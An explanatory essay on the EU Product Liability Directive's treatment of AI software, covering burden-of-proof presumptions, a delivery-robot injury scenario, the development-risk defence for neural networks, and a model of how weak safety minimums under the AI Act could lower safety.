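The Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a law from 1985. Under both laws, a maker has to pay for harm from a defective product even if the maker was not careless. The old law left it unclear whether software was a product. The new one covers software whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business.

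A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, which includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. So if Tesla sold a car that depended on its driver's constant attention, it could not defend the design by relying on the manual alone. But a car with only cameras would not be defective merely because a rival sold a better one with lidar.

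The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover purely financial losses or property used only for business. If an agent sent a customer's money to a thief, the customer would therefore have no claim under the directive, but might have one under a contract or another law. The directive gives the makers of such agents much less reason to invest in robustness than it gives the makers of robots.

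### A delivery robot in the snow

Suppose a delivery robot fails to detect a woman standing on a snowy pavement and knocks her over. She breaks her hip and loses €60,000. She has a witness and a hospital report, while the maker has the robot's recordings and its test results.

Under the old law, she had to prove, in many countries to a high degree of probability, that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury. Her expert might have to explain, without seeing the recordings, why a neural network had failed to detect her, because the old directive gave her no right to the recordings and national rules varied. The maker could also try to show that the robot had been safe when it left the factory and that a later software update had introduced the fault.

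Under the new law, she still has to prove her injury and formally bears the burden of proof for the rest of her claim. But she can begin with enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the witness's account and the weather report. The court must then order the maker to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the maker to present complicated data in a form she can understand.

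If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court also presumes a defect if she shows that the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or that an obvious malfunction caused the harm. The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A robot that drives into a stationary person might qualify, but a court could decide that even a good robot occasionally makes such a mistake.

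Even if the maker hands over everything, the cause may still be impossible to find in the network. If proving the defect would be excessively difficult, she has to show only that the robot was likely to be defective. She doesn't have to explain how the AI works, or why its workings make her case hard to prove. Test records with almost no snow in them would help her. If she establishes a defect and her injury is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.

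The maker can rebut each presumption, for instance with a recording that shows she slipped on ice before the robot arrived. It can't avoid liability by blaming its own software update. If a passer-by had distracted her, the maker would still owe her the full amount, though her own carelessness could reduce it. The Florida jury's verdict, by contrast, required Tesla to pay compensation only for its 33% share of the harm.

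These rules could change the maker's decision about snow. Suppose ten such accidents a year do €600,000 of harm in total, and the maker could prevent them all by keeping its robots indoors in heavy snow, at a cost of €200,000 in lost deliveries. If victims recover their losses in a quarter of cases, the maker pays €150,000 and leaves the robots on the street. If the new rules raise this to half, it would pay €300,000, so keeping them indoors is cheaper.

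Disclosure duties could still discourage a firm from testing for faults, because the firm may have to hand over bad results. But a lack of tests is a poor defence when the victim needs to show only that a defect is likely, and it doesn't help the firm argue that nobody could have found the fault.

### The defect nobody could have discovered

A maker can avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The court considers the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, so it doesn't matter what the maker's own engineers knew. The defence would fail for the robot because snow is a well-known condition.

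The defence is harder to apply to an input that nobody had imagined. Researchers have known for years that neural networks fail on some unusual inputs, but they can't list those inputs in advance. If a court regards this general weakness as the defect, the defence will almost never work for a neural network. The defence could often work if the court instead regards the specific failure as the defect, and firms would then have less reason to search for such failures. The European Parliament and Council favour the stricter reading in the directive's preamble, where they write that a maker should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

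The relevant knowledge also includes what scientists learn while the maker still controls the product. A firm that can update its robots remotely therefore can't rely only on what was known on the day of sale. Countries that had already abolished the defence may leave it abolished, and others may abolish it for particular kinds of product if they can show a public interest.

If a high-risk system breaches a safety duty in the AI Act, the victim can use the breach to have the court presume a defect. But a breach of Article 15 will be hard to show as long as "appropriate" has no agreed meaning. A firm that follows an approved standard gains some protection against action by the authorities, but it can still lose a case brought by a victim, because a product can meet a voluntary standard and still be less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

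### How a weak safety rule can lower safety

For many AI products, a large developer trains a general-purpose model and a specialist firm adapts it, for instance to summarise doctors' notes. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both firms. Safety in the paper is broader than robustness, but the same reasoning applies to any quality that both firms can improve.

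In the simplest version, the developer brings the product to a safety level *s*₀ and the specialist then raises it to *s*₁. Buyers pay more for a safer product, and each further improvement costs more than the last. If the firms split the revenue equally and the model's other constants are all 1, their profits are

*developer's profit = ½s₁ − s₀²*

*specialist's profit = ½s₁ − (s₁ − s₀)²*

Without regulation, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives, because beyond that point further safety costs it more than its half of the extra revenue. The developer invests 0.25 for the same reason, so the product's safety reaches 0.5. The developer would earn less if it invested less. If it invested nothing, the specialist would still add only 0.25, and the developer's profit would fall from 0.1875 to 0.125.

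Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.4, which is below the firms' current 0.5. If the developer invests nothing, the specialist must now add 0.4 instead of 0.25, and it will, because it still makes a small profit. The developer then earns 0.2 without spending anything, which is more than before, so it stops investing and safety falls to 0.4.

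The table shows this case and some others, calculated from the same equations.

| Minimum for developer | Minimum for specialist | Developer invests | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| None | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

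A minimum of 0.3 changes nothing, because the developer would earn only 0.15 by relying on it. A minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. A minimum above 0.5 raises safety, but the developer contributes just enough to keep the specialist from giving up, and takes all the profit.

With suitable minimums for both firms, safety doubles and both earn more. The firms could not have achieved this by promising each other to invest more, because each would gain by breaking its promise. The regulation makes the promises credible, as it would have for the two invented rivals that rushed to market.

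The full model includes performance as well as safety. In a later version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues prove that if both firms would have invested in both without regulation, some weak safety minimum for the specialist alone will backfire. This remains true if safety work makes performance more expensive, up to a limit. In their simulations, letting the firms renegotiate how they share revenue did not prevent the backfiring. A safety minimum for the developer alone never backfires in the model.

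### Whether the AI Act could backfire

The AI Act puts the Article 15 duties on the firm that supplies the high-risk system, which is often the specialist. Developers of general-purpose models must tell specialists what their models can and can't do. Developers of the most powerful models must also run adversarial tests on them, reduce large-scale risks and protect the models from attack. But none of these developer duties sets a general minimum for how well a model handles inputs such as a badly scanned medical record.

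The division of duties is therefore somewhat like the one that causes problems in the model, and the level of the Article 15 duty may also be like the level that causes problems there. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer defines a weak rule as one that demands no more than firms would have done without it. The Commission described roughly that situation when it wrote that firms would have to make their products work anyway. If authorities set the "appropriate" level just below what good firms already achieve, they could give developers a reason to do less.

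But Laufer writes that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law, and several of its assumptions fit the AI industry poorly. It assumes a single developer, which can cut its investment without losing the specialist to a rival, whereas a maker of medical software can choose among several general-purpose AI models. Those AI models also have many customers outside the high-risk categories, who would notice if they became less reliable. A developer is therefore unlikely to weaken an AI model for everyone to save money on the few customers who must comply with Article 15.

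The model also assumes that the specialist can make up for whatever the developer leaves out. This is realistic for some faults, since a specialist can check summaries against the original notes. It is less realistic for an AI model's tendency to obey hostile text, which a specialist can limit but not remove. If the developer neglected that problem, the specialist might be unable to comply at a reasonable cost and would not launch the product. The developer would then lose its share of the revenue, which gives it a reason to keep investing.

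The Product Liability Directive may correct some of the imbalance. If a defective general-purpose model makes a medical product defective, an injured patient can claim the full loss from either the model's developer or the specialist firm that made the product, and whichever pays can try to recover money from the other. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the specialist's design or instructions. Courts will therefore have to decide when a model that works well for most purposes is itself defective. If they rarely find such models defective, specialists will bear most of the liability as well as most of the duties under Article 15.
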